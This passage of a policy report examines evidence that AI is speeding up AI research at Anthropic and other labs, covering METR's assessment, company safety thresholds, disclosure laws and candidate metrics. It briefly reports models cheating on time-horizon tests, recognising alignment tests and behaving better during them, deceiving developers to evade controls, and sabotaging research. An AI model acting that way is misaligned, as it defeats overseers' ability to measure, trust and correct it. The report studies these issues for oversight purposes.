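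This was mostly AI helping people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" there. An 80% share of the acceleration is therefore compatible with people still directing nearly all the important work.

METR also had informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A true twelvefold speedup on a researcher's old tasks would fit a 40-hour week, including meetings and thinking, into three hours and 20 minutes. Respondents probably had in mind the tasks where AI helps most. The fourfold gain in March's staff survey is a poor comparison, because it was a median and came from a more carefully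 worded question.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Her argument has three steps.

The first goes from overall progress to software progress. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, better methods must account for the whole acceleration, so software progress must have more than doubled:

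software speedup = 1 + 1 / (software's share of earlier progress)

For total progress to double, software must now advance 2.5 times as fast if it previously supplied two-thirds of progress, or three times as fast if it supplied half. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses 2 to 3, because the doubling and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The second step is to estimate the speedup in research labour from the speedup in software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so with compute on its old trend, labour must speed up by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

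The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growing compute used to make up for this, but faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary uplift may be around 10.

Only the starting point comes from METR's assessment. Software's share of progress, the equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the old trend in experiment compute and the rising difficulty of ideas are all assumptions. If labour has a weight of 0.7, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 2.7 to 4.8, and if it has a weight of 0.3, the range becomes 10 to 39. If labour and experiment compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour can at most double software progress while compute stays on trend, so a software speedup of 2.5 would require more compute than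 the trend provides.

The third step is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs have to triple each year for algorithmic efficiency to triple. On that assumption, sustaining 2.5 times the old pace would take inputs that grow almost 16-fold a year. If AI labour has a weight of one half and has to supply all of the extra growth, the required uplift rises from about 6 at the start to 14 after three months and 32 after six. Cotra's figure of 10 would be too low within two months. It seems more likely that one of the assumptions is wrong than that researchers are working 32 times as fast.

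Cotra's figure is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, which she finds striking, but the agreement adds little evidence because the polls are very loose and the calculation could easily have given 3 or 30. The growth in Anthropic's merged code implied a researcher uplift of roughly 1.5 to 3 in the second quarter of 2026. Uplift may have grown considerably by October, but a rise to 10 in about five months would be very steep.

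She also warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But comparing two periods gives only the new pace and doesn't show whether it is still rising. METR reported no obvious bottlenecks over the next year, which makes further acceleration more plausible. Lorica (2026) considers this finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

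### The compute that came with the AI

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the effect METR attributes to AI would then come from that compute.

He uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. Researchers now have more ideas to test, so each unit of compute is worth more to the company. If the cost of an extra unit stays constant, and extra progress is as valuable as before, the company should keep adding compute until that has also grown K-fold:

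software speedup = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Splitting the credit by the exponents gives AI 55% and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, applies this split to METR's 80% and so attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI, 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% to neither.

If K is 2.5, software progress is 2.5 times as fast. AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, and the extra compute alone about 1.5 times. This also undermines Cotra's second step, because if experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, a software speedup of 2 to 3 needs an uplift of only 2 to 3, which is much closer to the estimate from Anthropic's code.

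The assumption that compute has a constant marginal cost is probably false, as Tadepalli concedes. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and both should become more expensive as it needs more. Suppose the marginal cost rises in proportion to compute raised to the power η. The company then stops adding compute sooner, and AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute becomes:

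AI's share = (0.55 + η) / (1 + η)

The last column in this table keeps METR's 20% for other factors.

| Rise in marginal cost each time compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 2-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 85% | 68% |
| No extra compute available at any price | 100% | 80% |

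According to Barlark, Tadepalli stresses that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which agrees with the middle column. But his main claim, that AI's share is below half, is also fragile, because a cost rise of just 15% with each doubling would bring the share back to half.

Tadepalli replies that labour and compute may be complements. One researcher told METR that the limits were now ideas and compute, no longer code. A company in that position would pay a great deal for more compute, and Barlark reports that AI's share would then stay under 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling.

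Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into experiments. AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli thinks this is very unlikely, because how to divide compute is among the decisions leading labs care about most.

Public spending figures suggest that Anthropic could not have made the full adjustment. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Experiment compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than its old trend. If that trend was fourfold a year, a further 2.5-fold increase means a tenfold rise in one year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and ten times that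 is $41 billion, more than the company's total compute spending.

This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same costs and spending is an imperfect measure of computing capacity. A smaller acceleration would also have needed less extra compute. Still, a partial adjustment seems much more likely than a full one. AI's share is probably above half, but below METR's 80% if METR's figure includes the effect of extra experiment compute.

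Tadepalli suggests that it might. METR may have credited AI with that effect because the compute became worth adding only once AI was there to use it. That would be reasonable for estimating what would have happened without AI, but a poor guide to what would happen if a regulator limited experiment compute. In the example with K at 2.5, such a limit would leave software progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast if software supplies two-thirds of it. Tadepalli concludes that his argument supports regulations that restrict research compute.

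The same distinction affects forecasts. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can keep adding more. If he is right about the past year, the acceleration depends on Anthropic continuing to add compute.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it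 hard to describe some redactions without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could accelerate other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals. This reason is plausible for details that reveal which methods worked, but less convincing for simple totals. Anthropic could publish experiment compute as an index starting at 100 in October 2025, which would reveal little about its methods and do much to answer Tadepalli's question.

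Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic had made compute allocation one of the three measures it published in September, so METR could have verified a figure that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

### What a reader can check

The conclusions differ greatly in how far an outsider can test them.

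| Conclusion | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models have improved faster | The models themselves, on public benchmarks | Very little |
| The faster pace continued in unreleased models | Whether the reported scores fit the claimed trend | Anthropic's scores, which METR did not reproduce |
| Training compute did not cause it | Rough outside estimates of compute | Anthropic's records and METR's reading of them |
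| AI caused about 80% of it | Whether public arguments make this plausible | METR's judgement of redacted evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck for the next year | Almost nothing | METR's judgement of redacted evidence |
| Researchers have about ten times the labour | Every step of Cotra's arithmetic | The doubling she starts from |

METR's assessment deserves some trust because METR disclosed its conflicts, gave figures that weaken its own headline and complained publicly about the redactions. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagrees with Anthropic, finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's guess of 80% could still be inaccurate, and METR called it substantially uncertain.

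Publishing everything might not have produced agreement either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain. A second team with the same access could show how much the conclusions depend on who reads the evidence. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they estimated AI's share independently before discussing it, the spread of their estimates would help show how much the evaluators' judgment matters, even if the evidence stayed secret.

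## What companies disclose, what the law requires and which figures can be bent

METR saw Anthropic's records because the company agreed to show them. Otherwise, outsiders depend on what AI companies choose to publish and what the law makes them report. The companies' most formal statements about automated research are in their safety policies, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development.

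### Three companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. Models meet the replacement test if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They meet the acceleration test if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.

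In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. Under Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute on its old trend, that requires a researcher uplift of about 7.

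The threshold was worded more loosely in February 2026, as AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of capabilities progress or the productivity of researchers, and clarified that it meant the former. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings differ greatly. In March, the median researcher in Anthropic's own poll had estimated a fourfold productivity gain, so by that estimate the company had already passed the threshold on the productivity reading.

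The current policy also drops the 2018–2024 baseline. This is an improvement because the pace of progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, largely due to reasoning models, so ordinary progress in 2025 could have looked like a doubling against the old baseline. However, Anthropic now has to decide which past period was free of significant help from AI, and choosing a slower period makes a doubling easier to reach.

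OpenAI's "High" threshold is equivalent to giving each researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. The baseline is the same researchers in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. If such an assistant doubled a researcher's output, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. OpenAI's threshold therefore seems considerably lower than Anthropic's acceleration test. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace in October and how much AI contributed to it, Anthropic's models would probably have crossed OpenAI's threshold too.

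Google DeepMind's policy lists machine-learning research among its critical capabilities. According to Chan and colleagues, it recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

| Threshold | What it measures | Comparison | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement test | Whether models could do all research staff's work | Human researchers' cost | Anthropic |
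| Anthropic, acceleration test | Pace of capabilities and AI's part in it | Expected pace, and fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help given to each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, machine-learning research | Potential to speed up AI development | Development without such a model | Google DeepMind |

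Crossing a threshold now restricts Anthropic less than it used to. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that pledge partly because competitors would carry on regardless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at the automated-research threshold the company now commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap. Its plans include ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems. Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments. The new policy therefore gives Anthropic less reason to deny crossing the threshold, but the public also gains less when Anthropic admits it.

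### Anthropic's statements in 2026

In April, Anthropic put itself well short of a doubling, at roughly a tenth of the uplift it thought one would take.

Its next risk report, published on August 14, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the main message was that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

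METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

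In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of July 15, was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed.

METR has the stronger argument. An indicator at 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and no available measure of progress is nearly that accurate. METR's main estimate in October had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, so a pace of 1.97 that was still rising would have been enough. Anthropic did have some reason to think its estimate was too high, and a doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out a doubt that the company had already put in writing. The public learned of that doubt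 only when METR published its review twelve weeks later.

The August estimate also casts doubt on the April one. If Anthropic had needed ten times its April uplift to double the pace, uplift would have had to grow almost tenfold in about four months, unless something else caused most of the acceleration. It seems more likely that Anthropic overestimated in April how far it was from doubling the pace.

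Anthropic soon reported being closer to the threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

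On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on an expectation is sensible for a safety policy, since waiting for proof would delay the precautions. But the statement is hard to check until the expected models exist, and it doesn't answer METR's question about the July models.

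### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's most prominent statements about automation have been goals with dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern.

OpenAI chose the "intern" goal, defined it and judged whether it had met it. The term has no agreed meaning, and OpenAI's definition required the system to complete only some of the tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. The 46% success rate that OpenAI reported in November for tasks of two to four hours is more informative, because it also counts failures.

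The announcement would have been easier to assess if OpenAI had published a list of tasks and a required success rate in 2025, as it still could for the 2028 goal. A test fixed in advance would also help readers compare OpenAI's announced goals with its safety threshold. The company placed its GPT-5.6 models below "High" only a few months before it announced the intern. The two statements are compatible, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer and OpenAI's models had improved in between. But a company that can define both terms as it likes could use them to appear advanced to investors and cautious to regulators.

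### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 is the main American law on the subject. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). According to Chan and colleagues, the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

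These large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is probably the closest any of the laws comes to requiring regular reports on automated research, but a company could comply without giving any figures for the extent of automation, researcher uplift or the pace of progress. The law concerns specific dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades human control, so faster research is relevant only if the company thinks it contributes to one of them.

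Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, although the state may share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government.

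Enforcement of California's SB 53 is weak. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX for 35 minutes of compute under their contract. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

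SB 53 protects California employees who report violations, and staff responsible for managing risk who report a specific and substantial danger. But an employee who knows only that research has become much faster than the company admits might not have evidence of either.

SB 53 may cover fewer of the important models as automated research succeeds, because its duties on internal use depend on a compute threshold. These duties concern "frontier models", which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, but the company's models below it may be exempt from these duties even if they are more capable. Faster software progress would make this more common, because better methods reduce the compute needed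 for a given level of capability.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could help a great deal if they cover companies' internal use of models. If they only check that a company follows its own framework, the results will depend on what the company promised to measure.

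The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations, so it probably covers many models that SB 53 misses. Companies can comply by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. They must also generally bring in outside evaluators for new frontier models. The code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, possibly including access to the model's reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards.

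Automated research is not one of the code's four risks, although a company might consider it a possible cause of losing control. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model a company keeps for its own researchers may therefore fall outside the rules, even though it could matter most for automation. None of these laws appears to require companies to report when their staff began using a new model, which was one of the most useful facts METR obtained from Anthropic.

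### Fourteen proposed metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues published the most complete proposal for filling these gaps. Their catalogue, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contains 14 metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from testing AI systems, and survey metrics come from asking staff. Operational metrics track day-to-day research, and organizational metrics cover a company's people, money and rules. Chan and colleagues rate how feasible it is to collect each metric and how sensitive the results would be.

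| Family | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's results on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experimental | Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
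| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
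| Organizational | Division of compute between uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Organizational | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organizational | Actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only research evaluations and staff surveys are both highly feasible and low in sensitivity. They are also among the measures companies publish most often, but both have serious weaknesses. Evaluations saturate, and METR showed how little Anthropic's 16-person survey could establish. The division of compute would be more informative, and companies already track it closely to control costs, but publishing it would reveal their resources and priorities to rivals. Commercial secrecy therefore seems a bigger obstacle to better data than the difficulty of collecting it.

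Several of the metrics concern oversight. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company could measure part of this gap by randomly sampling code changes, data analyses and training-run logs that AI produced. For each one, it would record whether a person reviewed it, any defects found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If defects became more common while the amount of review stayed the same, the work would need more oversight.

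To test its oversight, a company could instruct a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a copy of its research environment, then count how many attempts its monitors catch. This would show whether the company could detect sabotage, but not whether a model would attempt it without instructions. Companies could also record real attempts, some of which SB 53 already requires them to report, but a count would miss any that went undetected. They would also have to distinguish deliberate subversion from a misunderstood instruction.

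Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures. They suggest starting with AI's part in major decisions, attempted subversion, the division of compute and the capital share. Governments could publish industry-wide totals and let only officials or auditors see each company's figures. This would weaken the main commercial argument for secrecy, since rivals would not learn a company's numbers directly.

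When there are only a few leading companies, pooling their figures can hide an important outlier. Suppose three companies of equal size use 5%, 5% and 35% of their research compute on internal inference. The pooled figure is 15%, the same as if all three were at 15%. But one company's research agents could be enough to start a self-sustaining process, so the highest figure may matter more than the average. Pooling also gives three companies little confidentiality, because each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two. Confidential reports to a government that can act on them therefore seem more valuable than public averages, although averages would still be better than what outsiders have now.

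### How each measure can mislead

Chan and colleagues also warn that companies collect most of these figures themselves and could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies have reasons to overstate it too, because high figures for AI's output attract investors, customers and recruits. Those that sell coding agents also have a direct interest in showing that the agents work.

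The table lists the likely motives, the easiest way to bend each of the main measures and a check that would catch it.

| Measure | Who reports it, and what outsiders see | Motive | Easiest way to bend it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Companies and outside testers; public for released models | Overstate to customers, understate near a safety threshold | Train on similar tasks, or test with a weak scaffold | Outsiders run private tasks with a strong scaffold |
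| Controlled trials | Mostly outside researchers; public | Overstate if the sponsor sells AI tools | Choose tasks that suit AI | Fix the task list before assigning AI at random |
| AI's share of code | Companies; headline figure only | Overstate to investors and recruits | Change which text counts | Fixed definition and audited logs |
| Code per person | Companies; headline figure only | Overstate to investors and recruits | Merge wordy or trivial code | Median for a fixed group, and code still in use months later |
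| Staff estimates of uplift | Companies; selected results | Overstate to recruits, understate in a safety case | Leading questions or one-sided follow-up | Outside survey with neutral wording |
| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic; summary figures | Overstate to investors, understate to regulators | Move borderline tasks up or down a level | Outsiders regrade a random sample |
| Internal inference | OpenAI gives growth and spending per researcher; the share is hidden | Overstate to investors, understate to regulators | Count it as training | Auditor classifies a sample of computing jobs |
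| Capital share | Companies could report it; outsiders can only estimate it | Understate to regulators | Move costs between research and products | Comparison with audited accounts |
| Researcher headcount | Companies; partly visible on LinkedIn | Understate job losses | Relabel product staff as researchers | Fixed job categories and public profiles |
| Pace of model improvement | Outside testers; public for released models | Overstate to investors, understate to regulators | Change how long to hold models back | Dates when staff first got each model |
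| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies to governments; mostly hidden | Understate to protect reputation | Classify attempts as misunderstandings | Outsiders review a sample of logs |
| Statements about thresholds | Companies; public | Understate to avoid safety duties, overstate to investors | Choose a convenient baseline or leave out uncertainty | Outside reviewer reads the private version |

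Companies can bend many figures without stating anything false, by changing a definition, choosing a favorable baseline, or reporting growth without the underlying level. They could prevent much of this with little effort by publishing definitions in advance and, whenever one changes, reporting figures under both the old and new versions.

Several measures that should move together are also harder to manipulate than a single figure. If agents take over more of the research, internal inference, agent hours and the share of tasks that AI leads should all rise. To hide the change, a company would have to adjust several sets of records, which finance, engineering and research staff keep for different purposes. Comparing what a company tells different audiences provides another check. Anthropic's private and public risk reports differed in August, and an outsider who had read both could point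 out the difference.

Models can also distort measurements without anyone at the company intending it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours. A model that recognises an alignment test could also behave better during it than it would in real research. In November research listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. Companies could compare test results with logs of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

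## Which measures could tell the scenarios apart early

Even an accurate figure may not help to tell which scenario is under way. Perfectly audited code statistics, for example, would be useless if the same numbers would appear in every scenario. To tell two scenarios apart early, an observation must be much more likely in one than in the other, and it must arrive before the scenarios have visibly diverged.

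### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the first condition exact:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation in one branch divided by its probability in the other. Suppose someone has ruled out the assistance branch and assigns a probability of 25% to the self-sustaining branch and 75% to the bottleneck branch. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

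| Observation | Assistance | Bottleneck | Self-sustaining | Ratio of self-sustaining to bottleneck | New chance of self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code | 90% | 98% | 98% | 1.0 | 25% |
| Staff report a tenfold uplift | 10% | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 32% |
| The pace rises once | 20% | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 37% |
| The pace keeps rising for three more model generations while compute grows steadily | 2% | 10% | 60% | 6 | 67% |

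AI is likely to write 90% of the code in every scenario, so that measure doesn't help tell them apart. A research pace that keeps rising helps a great deal, because a bottleneck would usually have stopped the rise by then. The steady growth in compute matters because it rules out the easiest alternative explanation, that research sped up because the company bought compute at a faster rate.

Noise brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Ho and colleagues' test for a doubled pace, which has a 38% false alarm rate, cannot give a ratio above 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Treating related signals as independent pushes the ratio too far from 1. Five independent observations with a ratio of 1.4 each would have a combined ratio of 5.4. But AI's share of code, code per person and agent hours all rise when staff use agents more, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

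Forecasters can only estimate the true probabilities. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports how eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting events) assessed several hypothetical test results. They were asked, for example, how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. A forecaster who gives 10% without that result and 30% with it implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. Comparing these ratios would show whether two forecasters disagree about the strength of the evidence or only about their initial probabilities.

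Whether a signal is early depends on how fast the branches diverge. On November 5, METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That 16-week delay would hardly matter in the assistance branch, but if AI's contribution to the pace of research doubled every four months, the warning would arrive almost a full doubling late.

### What each branch predicts

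The next table gives rough judgements of what a leading company's figures should look like by the end of 2027 in each branch, based on how that branch works. Delay is the time between a change inside the company and when someone with access to the measure could detect it.

| Measure | Assistance | Bottleneck | Self-sustaining | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on well-specified tasks | Growth slows | Doubles every 3 to 5 months | Doubling time shrinks | None, and may lead | High above 16 hours |
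| Success on messy research tasks | Improves slowly | Improves, but some gaps persist | Gaps close within months | 1 to 3 months | Moderate |
| Controlled trials | Gains up to 2 times | Large gains on set tasks, small on whole projects | Large gains on both, growing with each model | 3 to 6 months | High |
| AI's share of code | Over 90% | Over 90% | Over 90% | Weeks | Low |
| Code per person | Levels off | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Weeks | High |
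| Researcher uplift | Stays around 2 or 3 | Reaches 5 to 10 with little effect on pace | Passes 10 and keeps rising | Weeks | Very high |
| Share of research that AI leads | Under half | Most, but little without supervision | Nearly all, much of it without supervision | 1 to 2 months | Moderate |
| Who chooses research directions | People | People, often from agents' proposals | Mostly agents | 1 to 3 months | Moderate |
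| Internal inference share | Stays small | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising | 1 month | Low if the definition is fixed |
| Researcher headcount | Grows | Grows | Grows, then stalls late | 6 to 12 months | High |
| Price of compute | Falls as chips improve | Holds steady or rises | Rises steeply | Days | High |
| Pace inside the company | Returns towards the old rate | Settles at a higher rate | Rises with each generation | 3 to 6 months | Moderate |
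| Pace of released models | As above | As above | As above | 6 to 12 months | Moderate to high |

The measures available soonest mostly distinguish the assistance scenario from the other two. Distinguishing a bottleneck from a self-sustaining process depends much more on who chooses the research and how the pace changes, both of which take longer to observe.

The price of compute is unusual among these measures because anyone can look it up within days. Todd expects it to move towards the value of what one more AI worker produces. In spring 2026, renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2 an hour, and he estimated that one could run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability. If AI became as good as a human remote worker, he thought the price could approach $50 an hour, roughly a white-collar wage. Compute had typically become about 30% cheaper each year, but its price rose 30% in the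 four months before he wrote. Demand from ordinary customers also raises the price, so it is a poor way to tell the scenarios apart, but such demand would explain a rise to $3 much more easily than a jump to $20.

### CSET's list of indicators

Toner and colleagues described a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) where participants listed indicators to watch. The group marked which ones seemed especially valuable and which seemed easy to collect.

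| CSET's rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Valuable and easy to collect | Length of tasks AI can do; direct measures of research progress; researchers' impressions |
| Valuable but harder | Messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of tasks staff delegate |
| Easy to collect | Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments; gap between internal and public models |
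| Neither | Benchmarks for ideas and for strategy; research spending; hiring patterns; changes in the tasks that make up research |

These ratings are for understanding automation in general, not for telling the scenarios apart. The last indicator in the table deserves more attention than its rating suggests. New kinds of human work would be evidence for the "expanding pie" scenario, and their absence as existing tasks are automated would be evidence against it. Companies could track this by asking researchers every few months what new kinds of work they have taken on.

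Toner and colleagues also arrange research skills on a ladder: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. If it moved from the second rung to the third faster than from the first to the second, that would be some evidence of acceleration, although the rungs may not be equally far apart. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, so an observer would have had to judge progress to those rungs from work inside companies.

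When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress explained it away by blaming poor software tools. Each side could have said beforehand how likely it thought the problem was to persist for another year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets a similar test for part of a prediction by Anthropic, counting that part as false if AI obviously cannot fully or almost fully automate AI research by the start of July 2027. Redwood expected the prediction to fail this test, with research engineering perhaps twice as fast by early 2027.

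### Pairs of measures

Some measures that are weak alone become much more useful in combination, because the second rules out an alternative explanation for the first.

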